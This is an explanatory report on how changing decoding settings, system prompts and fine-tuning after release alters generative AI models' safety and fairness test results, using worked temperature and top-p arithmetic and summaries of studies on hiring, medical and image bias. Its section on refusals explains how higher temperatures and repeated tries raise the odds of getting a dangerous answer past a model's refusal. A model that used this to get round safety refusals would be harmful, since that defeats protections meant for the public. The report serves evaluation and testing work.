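# How changing an AI model after release affects its safety and fairness test results

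## What is tested before release and what can be changed afterwards

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Before releasing one, a company usually tests whether it helps with dangerous requests (safety) and whether it treats some groups of people worse than others (fairness). The tests cover the model in one particular set-up. After release, other people can run the model with different settings, give it different standing instructions, or train it further on their own data. Each of these changes can alter the behaviour that the tests measured. Most people who make them mean no harm. For example, a firm may want more consistent answers, or a chatbot that handles questions about the firm's products well.

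### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare the draw to rolling a die, though the die is heavily loaded. Since every token becomes part of the input for the next, one chance draw can affect the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that happens to open with "Unfortunately" will probably be a refusal.

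The decoding settings are a few numbers that control how the software draws each token. The best known is temperature, which the software divides the scores by before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps. At temperature 1, it looks up the customer's order with probability 63.7% and denies the request with probability 1.9%. With the same scores, the probability of a denial falls to 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at temperature 2.

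Top-k and top-p are cut-offs that exclude rare tokens. Each rare token is improbable, but as Jurafsky and Martin explain, together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when the model spreads its probability widely and shrinks when one token dominates. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, stresses this advantage over a fixed k. With both methods, the software then scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they sum to one, and draws from them. In the customer-service example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 keeps three of the four steps and removes denial.

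Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of sampling one at random. Software treats a temperature of zero as a special case that means greedy decoding, because the sampling formula divides by the temperature. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time if everything else stays fixed. It also tends to produce dull, repetitive prose, so chatbots mostly sample, but a firm that wants a yes or no answer to each query may care much more about repeatability than style.

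Image generators have settings of their own. The important one here is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture.

### Fine-tuning and its cheap form

None of these settings changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that it acquired in training. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of questions and commands paired with good responses. Finally, in preference alignment, it learns from pairs of answers that people have marked as accepted or rejected. Much of a model's tendency to refuse requests comes from such pairs. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the question is how to embezzle money, and the accepted answer declines to help while the rejected one starts giving advice.

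Fine-tuning here means further training on new data after a model's release. It adjusts the model's existing weights or adds new ones. The purpose is often mundane. For example, OpenAI describes how the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write better explanations of why a job might suit a particular person. The fine-tuned model worked with prompts that were 80% shorter, and Indeed went from sending under one million of these messages a month to roughly 20 million. This fine-tuning was benign, but it still changed a model that now writes to job seekers on a very large scale.

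Full fine-tuning updates every weight and takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might learn one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, multiply them together, and add the product to the original. The two smaller tables hold 65,536 numbers between them, 0.4% of the original total. LoRA costs less and needs less training data than full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning has the higher potential quality, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. An addition this small can still change behaviour considerably, because the product of the two tables is a full-sized table that can shift all 16.8 million weights.

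### The configuration, and who controls it

In this report, a model's configuration means everything that determines its behaviour in use. It includes the weights, the decoding settings and the system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's input without showing it to them. System prompts can be long, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. The configuration also includes filters, which are separate programs that screen inputs or outputs, and the serving software that runs the model on hardware.

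Serving software usually makes only a small difference, but it can shift the token probabilities before a token is sampled. Hydari and Iqbal list several ways this can happen, including through numerical precision and which other requests the hardware processes in the same batch. They also note that things outside the model, such as retrieved documents and live databases, change its input. A test result therefore applies to a particular configuration, and the model's name identifies only part of that configuration.

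Who can change the configuration depends on how people access the model. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish providers, who make a model available to others, from deployers, who build it into a product or use it in their own work. Meta is a provider when it publishes its Llama models. The payments company Klarna is a deployer when it runs a customer assistant on OpenAI's models. An end user is a person who uses the product. A modifier is anyone who alters a model after its release, and may also be a provider, deployer or end user.

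Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly offer access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The customer can change only what the provider allows.

| Access and part of the configuration | Provider | Deployer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| API: weights | Yes | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider has one | No |
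| API: decoding settings | Sets defaults and limits | Within those limits | Only if the product has a control for it |
| API: system prompt | Can add instructions of its own | Writes it | Can only add messages that rank below it |
| API: filters and serving software | Yes | Can add filters of its own | No |
| Open weights: every part | Only until release | Yes | Everything, after downloading the weights; otherwise only what the product exposes |

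The table ranks messages according to OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response*, where developer or system instructions take precedence over the user's.

The options in the API rows are changing. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, though models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying versions. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models. Some providers have also started to withdraw the sampling controls, as OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* records for Claude Opus 4.7.

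A deployer can also change a decoding setting without noticing. The API documentation for Kimi, a line of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists default temperatures of 0.0, 0.6 and 1.0 for three different model families. A customer who keeps the default setting and moves from one family to a newer one therefore changes the temperature as well as the weights.

### What the tests measure

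Safety tests mostly send a model dangerous or abusive requests and count how often it refuses or gives a harmful answer. A good test also includes harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model that refuses everything is useless. In red teaming, people or other models write prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the percentage of those prompts that succeed. Since sampling is random, the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the decision to refuse or comply differs between samples or settings.

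Fairness tests fall into two broad groups because there are two broad kinds of harm. When a model helps allocate something, such as a job or a loan, the natural measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that gets a favorable decision. Dividing a group's rate by that of the most selected group gives the selection-rate ratio. Under longstanding US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, a rough screen known as the "four-fifths rule". If an employer interviews 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.76, which is low enough to warrant a review. Raman and colleagues decline to prescribe fixed outcomes such as the 80% threshold for general-purpose models, arguing that fairness depends on a context nobody knows in advance.

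Developers can run this sort of test before anyone has deployed the model. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did so at Anthropic in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, using 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to make an applicant a job offer. They varied only the age, gender and race of the person described, which gave 9,450 questions, and compared the answers with those for a 60-year-old white man. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. They recorded the model's probability of "yes" as the next token, which measures a leaning precisely and is more sensitive than counting answers. An applicant, however, receives a yes or a no, and the decoding settings determine how the probability becomes that answer.

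Often the model makes no decision and only writes something that a person relies on. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, had five small language models summarise 250 invented résumés for a social-work job. Each résumé appeared in four versions, identical except for a name and email address typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. By a standard measure of summary quality, every model treated the groups almost equally. Another language model, playing the hiring manager, then read the summaries by Llama-2-7B and picked white candidates for interview at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic ones. Because the manager was simulated, the size of the gap is weak evidence about real hiring. If the figure means five percentage points, the gap would pass the four-fifths rule unless the manager interviewed fewer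 than a quarter of the white candidates. The more useful finding is that a model can do well on one fairness measure, such as summary quality, while groups fare differently on the measure that matters to applicants, which here is the chance of an interview.

The second type of fairness test measures how generated content portrays people. A tester might ask the model for many descriptions of people from different groups, then use a classifier, a program that sorts or scores content, to count how many are negative or toxic. With images, the classifier might score how sexualised each picture is, and the tester compares the average scores for women of different ethnic groups. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply to these tests because they don't measure decisions about people, such as who gets a job.

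Some testers want a guarantee as well as a measured number. A fairness certificate states, with a given level of confidence, that a disparity stays under a limit for a particular configuration and set of prompts. It might state, with 95% confidence, that the gap in selection rates between men and women is below five percentage points for this model, at this temperature, with this system prompt, on applications like these. The guarantee applies only under those conditions. In a neighbouring field, *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that computes bounds on the probability of a model's outputs. These bounds likewise hold only if the decoding strategy stays the same throughout, because the strategy defines those probabilities.

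### A hiring tool at two temperatures

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads a job application and answers yes or no to an interview. The vendor tests it at temperature 1 on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Each application from one group has a 55% chance of a yes, and each from the other group has a 48% chance. The ratio is 0.87, which is above four-fifths, so the vendor reports a pass. The employer who buys the tool wants the same application to get the same answer every time, and sets the temperature to zero. The tool now always gives the more likely answer, which is yes for the first group and no for the second, so the selection rates become 100% and zero.

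If the test figures were instead 60% and 52%, the ratio would again be 0.87, but at temperature zero both groups would get a yes every time and the gap would vanish. The two tools have the same test result but end up at opposite extremes, and the employer can't tell from the reported ratio which one they have bought. The change would be less abrupt in a real pool, because real applicants differ in more than their names. Still, it was reasonable for the employer to want a consistent hiring process.

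Zollo and colleagues named this kind of user modification as one of four obstacles to testing generative AI for discrimination, and showed with an image generator that changing the guidance scale alone can create a gap between groups. A second obstacle is that generated text does not correspond neatly to decisions, as the résumé summaries illustrate. A third is that real use involves long conversations, while most tests ask a single question. In their experiments, one model looked more biased than a larger model from the same family on single questions, but less biased in conversation. The fourth is that the tests themselves are unstable. When they had seven different models write the red-team prompts, the chatbot that did worst overall looked like the fairest of the four on the prompts from one of those models.

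Testers could make progress on those other three before release by using better measures, longer conversations and a wider panel of attackers. User modification is harder to address this way because the relevant configuration may not exist until a user creates it.

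## How temperature and token cut-offs change the gap between groups

A provider can sometimes calculate in advance how a change in decoding settings would affect a model's answers. This is easiest when the answer is a single token, such as yes or no, because the model's scores for the possible tokens determine how often each answer comes up at any temperature.

Let zᵢ be the score of token i and T the temperature. The probability of drawing the token is

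pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. The odds of token i against token j are exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), and the logarithm of those odds (the log-odds) is (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the log-odds, and doubling the temperature halves them. The difference zᵢ − zⱼ is the margin between the two tokens.

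*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's probabilities for the next word in a sentence about rainbows and the dispersion of light. At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, so the odds are about 76 to 1. Raising the temperature to 3 should reduce the odds to their cube root, about 4.2 to 1, and the listed probabilities of 34.4% and 8.1% match this.

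A model's strong preference for one answer can persist at a high temperature. In an experiment in *B-score* (2025), a test of bias in language models, GPT-4o favoured the number 7. At temperature zero it gave its most likely answer every time, and at 1.5 it still picked 7 about 40% of the time.

### A hiring decision

The next three examples are invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In the first, a model answers yes or no to whether an applicant should get an interview. The margin of yes over no is +0.2 for everyone in group A and −0.2 for everyone in group B.

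At temperature 1, the model says yes to 55% of group A and 45% of group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. The difference between the yes and no logits is about 0.2 for group A and −0.2 for group B, so the ratio at temperature T is exp(−0.2/T). The model therefore passes only if T is at least about 0.90. At 0.5, the ratio is 0.67. Under greedy decoding, the model always selects group A and never group B.

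The margins correspond to a measure testers already record. Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination score for Claude 2.0 is the difference in log-odds of "yes" between a group and the baseline. A score of +1.0 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%, or to 88% if a deployer halved the temperature. This kind of score is more useful here than a selection rate because anyone who also knows the baseline can convert it to another temperature.

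A lower temperature does not always widen the gap, as the second hiring tool in the previous section showed. That tool answered yes for 60% of one group and 52% of the other, so both margins are positive. The table compares it with the tool in this example and includes the temperatures in between.

| Temperature | Yes rates, margins +0.2 and −0.2 | Ratio | Yes rates, both margins positive | Ratio |
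|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.90 | 55.1% and 51.0% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 55.0% and 45.0% | 0.82 | 60.0% and 52.0% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% and 40.1% | 0.67 | 69.2% and 54.0% | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 73.1% and 26.9% | 0.37 | 88.4% and 59.9% | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 98.2% and 1.8% | 0.02 | 99.97% and 83.2% | 0.83 |
| Greedy | 100% and 0% | 0 | 100% and 100% | 1.00 |

The second tool fails at temperatures 0.5 and 0.2, although it passes at temperature 1 and passes perfectly under greedy decoding. A vendor who tested only at temperature 1 and with greedy decoding would miss these failures.

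Greedy decoding can also hide a large difference between groups. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) imagine a model choosing between two brands of nappies. A price cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 0.01 to 0.49, but the greedy choice stays the same. If two groups of applicants had those probabilities of a yes, greedy decoding would reject both groups every time.

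### Negative remarks and the choice of measure

As a second example, suppose a model writes short descriptions of people, some of which include a negative remark. The margin of including one is −3 for group A and −2 for group B. At temperature 1, negative remarks appear in 4.7% of descriptions of group A and 11.9% of descriptions of group B. At temperature 2, the figures are 18.2% and 26.9%.

Whether raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the model fairer depends on the measure. Group B goes from 2.5 times as likely as group A to attract a remark to only 1.5 times as likely, but the gap between them grows from 7.2 percentage points to 8.7. (The gap peaks at about nine points near temperature 1.6, then shrinks as both rates approach 50%.) The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Group B's rate of remark-free descriptions falls from 92% of group A's to 89%, so by that ratio the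 model becomes slightly less fair. Both groups also attract remarks more often at temperature 2, which none of these comparisons shows.

Researchers measure the gap between groups in different ways. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found a difference of 1.60 to 3.78 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates, depending on the model. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) applies the four-fifths rule to numerical ratings, which requires choosing which rating counts as a pass. With a pass mark of 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. With a pass mark of 5, women passed more often than men, though there were too few data for a precise estimate. A claim that some temperature "reduces bias" is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is stated. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022),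 in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, also found that changing the settings can reverse which group fares better.

### Refusals and repeated tries

In the third example, a model receives a dangerous request, and refusing has a margin of 4 over complying. The model complies 1.8% of the time at temperature 1 and 11.9% at temperature 2.

A user can also ask more than once. If each try fails with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Over ten tries, that chance is 17% at temperature 1 and 72% at temperature 2. The user needs 39 tries for an even chance of getting an answer at temperature 1, and six at temperature 2. A product can have the same effect without anyone intending harm, for example by generating ten drafts and showing the user all of them.

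The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average q can mislead. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), an average of 8.1% of samples at temperature 2 did not preserve a refusal that the model gave under greedy decoding. If every prompt had that failure rate, 57% of them would fail at least once in ten tries. The actual share of prompts with a coherent non-refusal was between 14.5% and 38.2%, depending on the model. Some of the 8.1% was garbled text, which doesn't count as a coherent non-refusal. A few prompts with high failure rates can also account for many of the failures.

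### What the cut-offs do

Top-p and top-k remove tokens, so they can turn a gradual change into a sudden one. In the hiring example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.5 has the same effect as greedy decoding, because the more likely answer in each group ("yes" at 55% for group A, "no" for group B) reaches 50% on its own and the other answer is removed. A top-k of 1 also has this effect. A top-p of 0.9 changes nothing, because neither answer reaches 90% on its own and both are kept.

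That same top-p of 0.9, a common setting for tidying up text by removing rare outcomes, does affect the negative remarks. For group A, the probability of leaving the remark out is 95.3%. This is above the 90% cut-off, so the software discards the remark and its rate falls to zero. For group B, the probability of leaving it out is 88.1%, just under the cut-off, so the remark still appears 11.9% of the time.

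With refusals, the danger is that a test finds no failures. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the refusal has a 98.2% probability and the software discards the alternative, so the model refuses every time. Above a temperature of about 1.82, the refusal's probability drops below 90%, the software keeps the alternative, and the failure rate jumps from zero to 10%. A tester who tried only temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5 would have no warning of the jump.

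Min-p, a newer cut-off, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. With only two possible tokens, min-p at 0.1 has much the same effect as top-p at 0.9. In the refusal example, the jump with min-p comes at a temperature of about 1.74.

Top-p and min-p differ more over a full vocabulary at high temperature. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, observed that most of the probability is usually on between one and a thousand tokens. Raising the temperature spreads it over many more, so top-p has to keep more tokens to reach its total. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, top-p keeps "water", "moisture" and "a" among others, which leaves "light" with 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%.

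Researchers dispute how much better min-p is in practice. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on school mathematics at temperature 1.5, and it got 18.4% of answers right with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence and found no general advantage in quality or diversity. After they corrected for making twelve comparisons, the original human ratings favoured min-p in only one, at temperature 3. When they tuned each method equally on the mathematics test, min-p generally did no better than the others. They mainly object to the claim that min-p gives better text overall, and accept that it has some advantage at high temperatures, where every method scores worse than at lower ones.

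That narrower advantage is the one that matters for safety. High temperatures used to be mostly useless because the text became incoherent. With Llama 3.1's default top-p of 0.9, Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 99.97% of the answers at temperature 2 as degenerate. When they switched that model to p-less sampling, a cut-off that users don't have to set, the text stayed coherent. *p-less Sampling* (2025) likewise reports strong results over a range of temperatures at which other methods declined. As more software adopts such cut-offs, users have more reason to choose temperatures that a provider might once have considered useless and left untested.

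The results also depend on whether the software applies the temperature or the cut-off first. Most of the calculations above assume that the temperature comes first. If a top-p cut-off of 0.9 comes first, it removes the alternative in the refusal example, and no temperature applied afterwards can restore it. The failure rate at temperature 2 is then zero instead of 11.9%, with the same model and the same two settings. Both orders are used in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the min-p researchers switched from one to the other between their two human studies.

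Some methods avoid the problem by computing the cut-off from the raw scores. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces min-k, which sorts the scores and finds the steepest drop, giving more weight to drops near the top. It measures each drop as a fraction of the range of scores. Dividing every score by T changes the drop and the range by the same factor, so the same tokens remain at every temperature. Top-k also keeps the same tokens, because temperature never changes their ranking. With either method, temperature still changes the odds among the remaining tokens, so the hiring gap would still change whenever both answers were among them.

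### Where the simple examples stop applying

Real applicants differ within each group. Suppose the margins in the hiring example follow a bell curve in each group, centred on +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then about 0.85 at temperature 1 and 0.73 under greedy decoding, which fails the test but is far from excluding a whole group. With a standard deviation of 2, even greedy decoding gives 0.85 and passes. The most drastic results occur only when many people are close to the borderline, with one group all above it and the other all below it. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B by having it write stories about people in 60 occupations. Going from temperature 1 to greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%.

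Most answers also contain many tokens, and the formula applies to each token separately, so two models that both approve 60% of applications at temperature 1 can have different approval rates at lower temperatures. Suppose the first model opens with "No" 40% of the time, "Yes" 30% and "Certainly" 30%. At a temperature of 0.5 it approves 53% of applications, and with greedy decoding it rejects them all. Suppose the second opens with "No" 40% of the time and "Yes" 60%, and chooses between two equally likely phrasings only after "Yes". At a temperature of 0.5 it approves 69%, and with greedy decoding it approves them all.

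Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example in which answers with an uncertain opening get a probability of 0.308 when the temperature is lowered token by token and 0.213 when whole answers are sharpened. Testers therefore need more than the overall approval rate to predict how temperature will affect longer answers.

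The token that settles the decision may not come first. When Sun and Zhang ran GPT-4o 16,000 times on a choice between nappy brands, the deciding token came about sixth on average, after openings such as "I would choose". They found that temperatures below 1 over-represented the dominant brand and temperatures above 1 evened out the shares. This matches the direction given by the formula, but the size of the effect may differ because temperature also affects which opening the model writes, and the opening affects the probabilities at the deciding token.

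A diffusion language model starts with a page of blanks and fills them in over several passes, so its software must also choose which blanks to fill first. Che and colleagues compared the gender of characters in stories by one such model, LLaDA, with the model's own probabilities. When the software chose blanks without regard to the words drawn for them, the slope relating the two sets of log-odds fell roughly as 1/T, much as the formula predicts. LLaDA's default rule gives priority to blanks whose drawn word is probable, which gives the majority option a second advantage. Under that rule, the stories exaggerated the model's probabilities at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, with a slope above 1.4 where 1 would mean an exact match.

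When a model reasons before answering, random sampling affects the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes this formally as a sequence of probability distributions over the final answer, one for each point in the reasoning. Once the reasoning has concluded that a candidate deserves an interview, a "yes" is almost certain, and the temperature at the last token hardly matters. Temperature has much more effect earlier, when it can change whether the model dwells on a gap in the applicant's employment. *Thought Branches* (2025), which includes a résumé-screening case, argues for rerunning the reasoning many times from different points, because a single run shows only one of many possible arguments. For a fairness test of such a model, the share of complete runs that end in "yes", measured at the temperature the employer will use, is much more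 informative than the probability of "yes" at the end of one run.

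## Experiments on decoding settings, system prompts and measured bias

The temperature formula gives exact probabilities for a single token whose scores are known. Experiments on whole sentences, pictures and decisions have produced much messier results.

### Negative remarks from two early models

Dhamala and colleagues at Amazon ran the first systematic study of how decoding settings affect measured bias in 2022. They used GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are primitive by today's standards. Their prompts were sentence openings that name a group, such as "The man worked as", and the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about men and women. They varied top-p from 0.1 to 0.9, top-k from 10 to 2,000 and temperature from 0.4 to 0.9. For each prompt at each setting, they generated 100 continuations and cut each off after one sentence.

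Two programs then scored the sentences. One used a word list and rules about context to measure sentiment, or emotional tone. The other was a classifier for regard, which is whether a sentence presents the group as worthy of respect.

When only top-k was changed, the share of GPT-2's sentences about Asian people that showed negative regard ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%. GPT-2's text about Christians scored better on sentiment than its text about Muslims at low values of top-p, but worse above about 0.65. A popular software library had a default top-p of 0.9 at the time, so a tester who kept that default and a user who chose 0.5 would have disagreed about which religion the model was biased against.

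Gaps between groups generally narrowed as the settings became more random, but the text also became more negative. As the temperature rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the share of GPT-2's sentences showing negative regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap fell from 11 percentage points to about 5 because negative regard rose faster for women. Choosing a setting by the gap alone would therefore favor the one with the most negative sentences about both groups. Scaling the log-odds with the single-token formula predicts 32% for women and 39% for men at the higher temperature, which is fairly close given that the measurements are of whole sentences.

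The exact numbers matter little now because developers are unlikely to build a product on GPT-2. The regard classifier is also imperfect, although its scores correlated at 0.72 with human labels on a sample of badly written sentences. The warning about comparing studies is still relevant. Of ten earlier fairness papers that Dhamala and colleagues list, three gave no decoding settings and the other seven used a variety of settings.

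### Guidance scale and pictures of women

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step the model predicts how to change the noisy image. With guidance, it makes this prediction twice, once with the user's prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the software combines the two:

guided prediction = v(∅) + w × [v(c) − v(∅)]

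Here v is the model's prediction and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the empty-prompt term cancels out, leaving the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the software exaggerates whatever the prompt changed in the prediction. The formula contains no set of known images, although Zollo and colleagues describe a high value as forcing the picture closer to such a set.

The formula also shows why guidance could matter for fairness. Suppose the prompts "a white woman" and "a hispanic woman" start from the same noise. The empty-prompt prediction is the same for both, so it cancels when one guided prediction is subtracted from the other, and the difference is w × [v(hispanic) − v(white)]. At the first step, the difference between the groups is therefore proportional to the guidance scale w, much as the margin between two tokens is proportional to 1/T. After that the two images diverge,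 so the empty-prompt predictions no longer cancel exactly and this simple proportionality no longer holds.

Zollo and colleagues generated 128 pictures for each of four prompts: a photo of a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic woman. They repeated this at guidance scales from 3 to 13 and ran a classifier that scores images for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content. At a scale of 3, the four groups had similar scores. As the scale rose, the score for Hispanic women climbed quickly while the others stayed low, and the gap was large from about 7 upward.

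The experiment used one model, one classifier and one prompt template, so it can't show how common the problem is. The classifier might also be biased. A constant bias against Latina women would have appeared at a guidance scale of 3 too, so it is a poor explanation for the rise, but strong guidance could still have some visual side effect that triggers the classifier. The most natural explanation is that the model associated the word "hispanic" with sexualised pictures and guidance amplified the association, but Zollo and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiment does show that a test at one guidance scale can miss a gap that appears at another.

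### Toxicity judgements

A low temperature seems right for content moderation, since a moderator should be consistent. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "[group] should not be allowed to live here" and asked for the probability that each was hateful. A fair model would give the same answer whichever group the sentence named. They measured how much the probability for the same sentence varied with the group named, and how much the effect of naming a given group varied from sentence to sentence.

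One study tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on three datasets and concluded that low temperatures give the most reliable fairness. Its results only partly support this. Across two models, three datasets and two measures, temperature 0 was best or joint best in six of the twelve comparisons. On the first measure, it won on all three datasets with Llama, but on the second measure it won only one comparison out of six.

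A more serious problem is that Ren and colleagues ran the temperature test with their own bias correction, FairToT, switched on. FairToT shows the model all versions of a sentence together and instructs it to give them nearly equal probabilities, adding small offsets in a repeating pattern of −0.01, 0 and +0.01. Those offsets alone have a variance of about 0.000067, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average variance was between 0.000068 and 0.000079 at every temperature. The model was following the instruction, so temperature could have almost no effect on the variance.

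Llama followed the instruction to be even-handed less reliably. On two datasets, its average variance was about 0.00007 at temperature 0 and over 0.006 at 0.5. The higher figure is equivalent to a spread of roughly eight percentage points between groups. At temperature 1, the variance fell to about 0.002. So temperature can affect how well a small model obeys such an instruction. The experiment provides little evidence about moderation without that instruction.

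### Hiring and medical decisions

Some current models accept a custom temperature or top-p only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's API had this restriction for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, so Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) used the default settings when they tested both models as CV screeners in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. They added a gender, an ethnicity or a region of origin to 572 CVs, either stated outright or implied by a name, and found no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or rankings.

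The shortlists varied even when the CVs stayed the same. The researchers ran the original CVs seven times and used the average scores to build a reference shortlist of five for each job. In a typical run, about 30% of the people on the reference shortlist missed Luna's top five, and 18% missed Sol's, partly because of ties at the cut-off. Adding demographic details changed the shortlists about as much as rerunning the model did, or less.

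Noise on this scale can hide bias. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a small model that outputs probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. JEV's scores varied by 0.5 points out of 100 between runs, compared with 4.1 for Luna, and the researchers detected demographic effects of up to 0.37 points. Luna's estimated effects were similar in size but could not be distinguished from zero. Effects this small would rarely matter to an applicant, but the noise in Luna's scores could also hide somewhat larger ones.

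Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out exactly how this happens. Suppose a medical model admits a patient with probability p, and an otherwise identical patient of another race with probability q. If the model decides each case once, the chance that the two decisions differ is

½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

If a model admits one patient with probability p and another with probability q, the rate at which the two get different decisions has two parts. The first is the average rate at which two runs on the same patient differ, and the second, which comes from bias, is the square of the gap between p and q. If p is 50% and q is 60%, the two patients get different decisions 50% of the time, but two runs on the same patient already differ 49% of the time on average. The ten-point gap in admissions adds only one percentage point. Recording which patient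 the model favoured each time solves this problem, because noise can favour either patient while bias mostly favours the same one.

To measure noise in practice, the researchers ran six models repeatedly on 16 invented medical cases. Between two identical runs, the models changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their decisions, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. In another model, hosted by an outside company, it reduced the disagreement from 10.0% to 2.4%. The researchers did not measure whether the gap between patient groups also changed.

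Many testers pick temperature zero because it reduces noise. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit set in Japan, used only temperature zero, with one run per condition. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested résumé screening, also used zero because higher temperatures add variability and can shift the average. Temperature zero suits researchers who want clean comparisons, but if a higher temperature shifts the average, the results at zero may not apply to an employer who uses one.

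Temperature zero can also make a model look more certain than it is. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had models simulate patients' answers to a depression questionnaire on which a score of 10 is the threshold for treatment. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and patient group, at least 20% of the default runs fell on each side of the threshold. This split did not appear at temperature zero.

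### Direct tests of temperature

Several studies changed the temperature and measured bias. *FAIRGAMER* (2025) had DeepSeek-V3.2 make decisions for video-game characters, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by at most about 5%. *DIF* (2025), a benchmark for implicit bias, found noise and no clear pattern across models. However, the test took the most common of three answers, which weakens this null result because voting removes some of the randomness that a higher temperature adds.

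In two other studies, lowering the temperature strengthened gender bias in some cases. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested whether models associate particular places with men or with women. Temperature made little difference to most models, but DeepSeek's 7B chat model sometimes gave men and women almost equal probabilities, and a temperature near zero turned that small difference into a strong preference. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B chose between gendered pronouns. When the context did not prime a pronoun, its choices followed cultural stereotypes more closely at a temperature of 0.3 than at 0.7.

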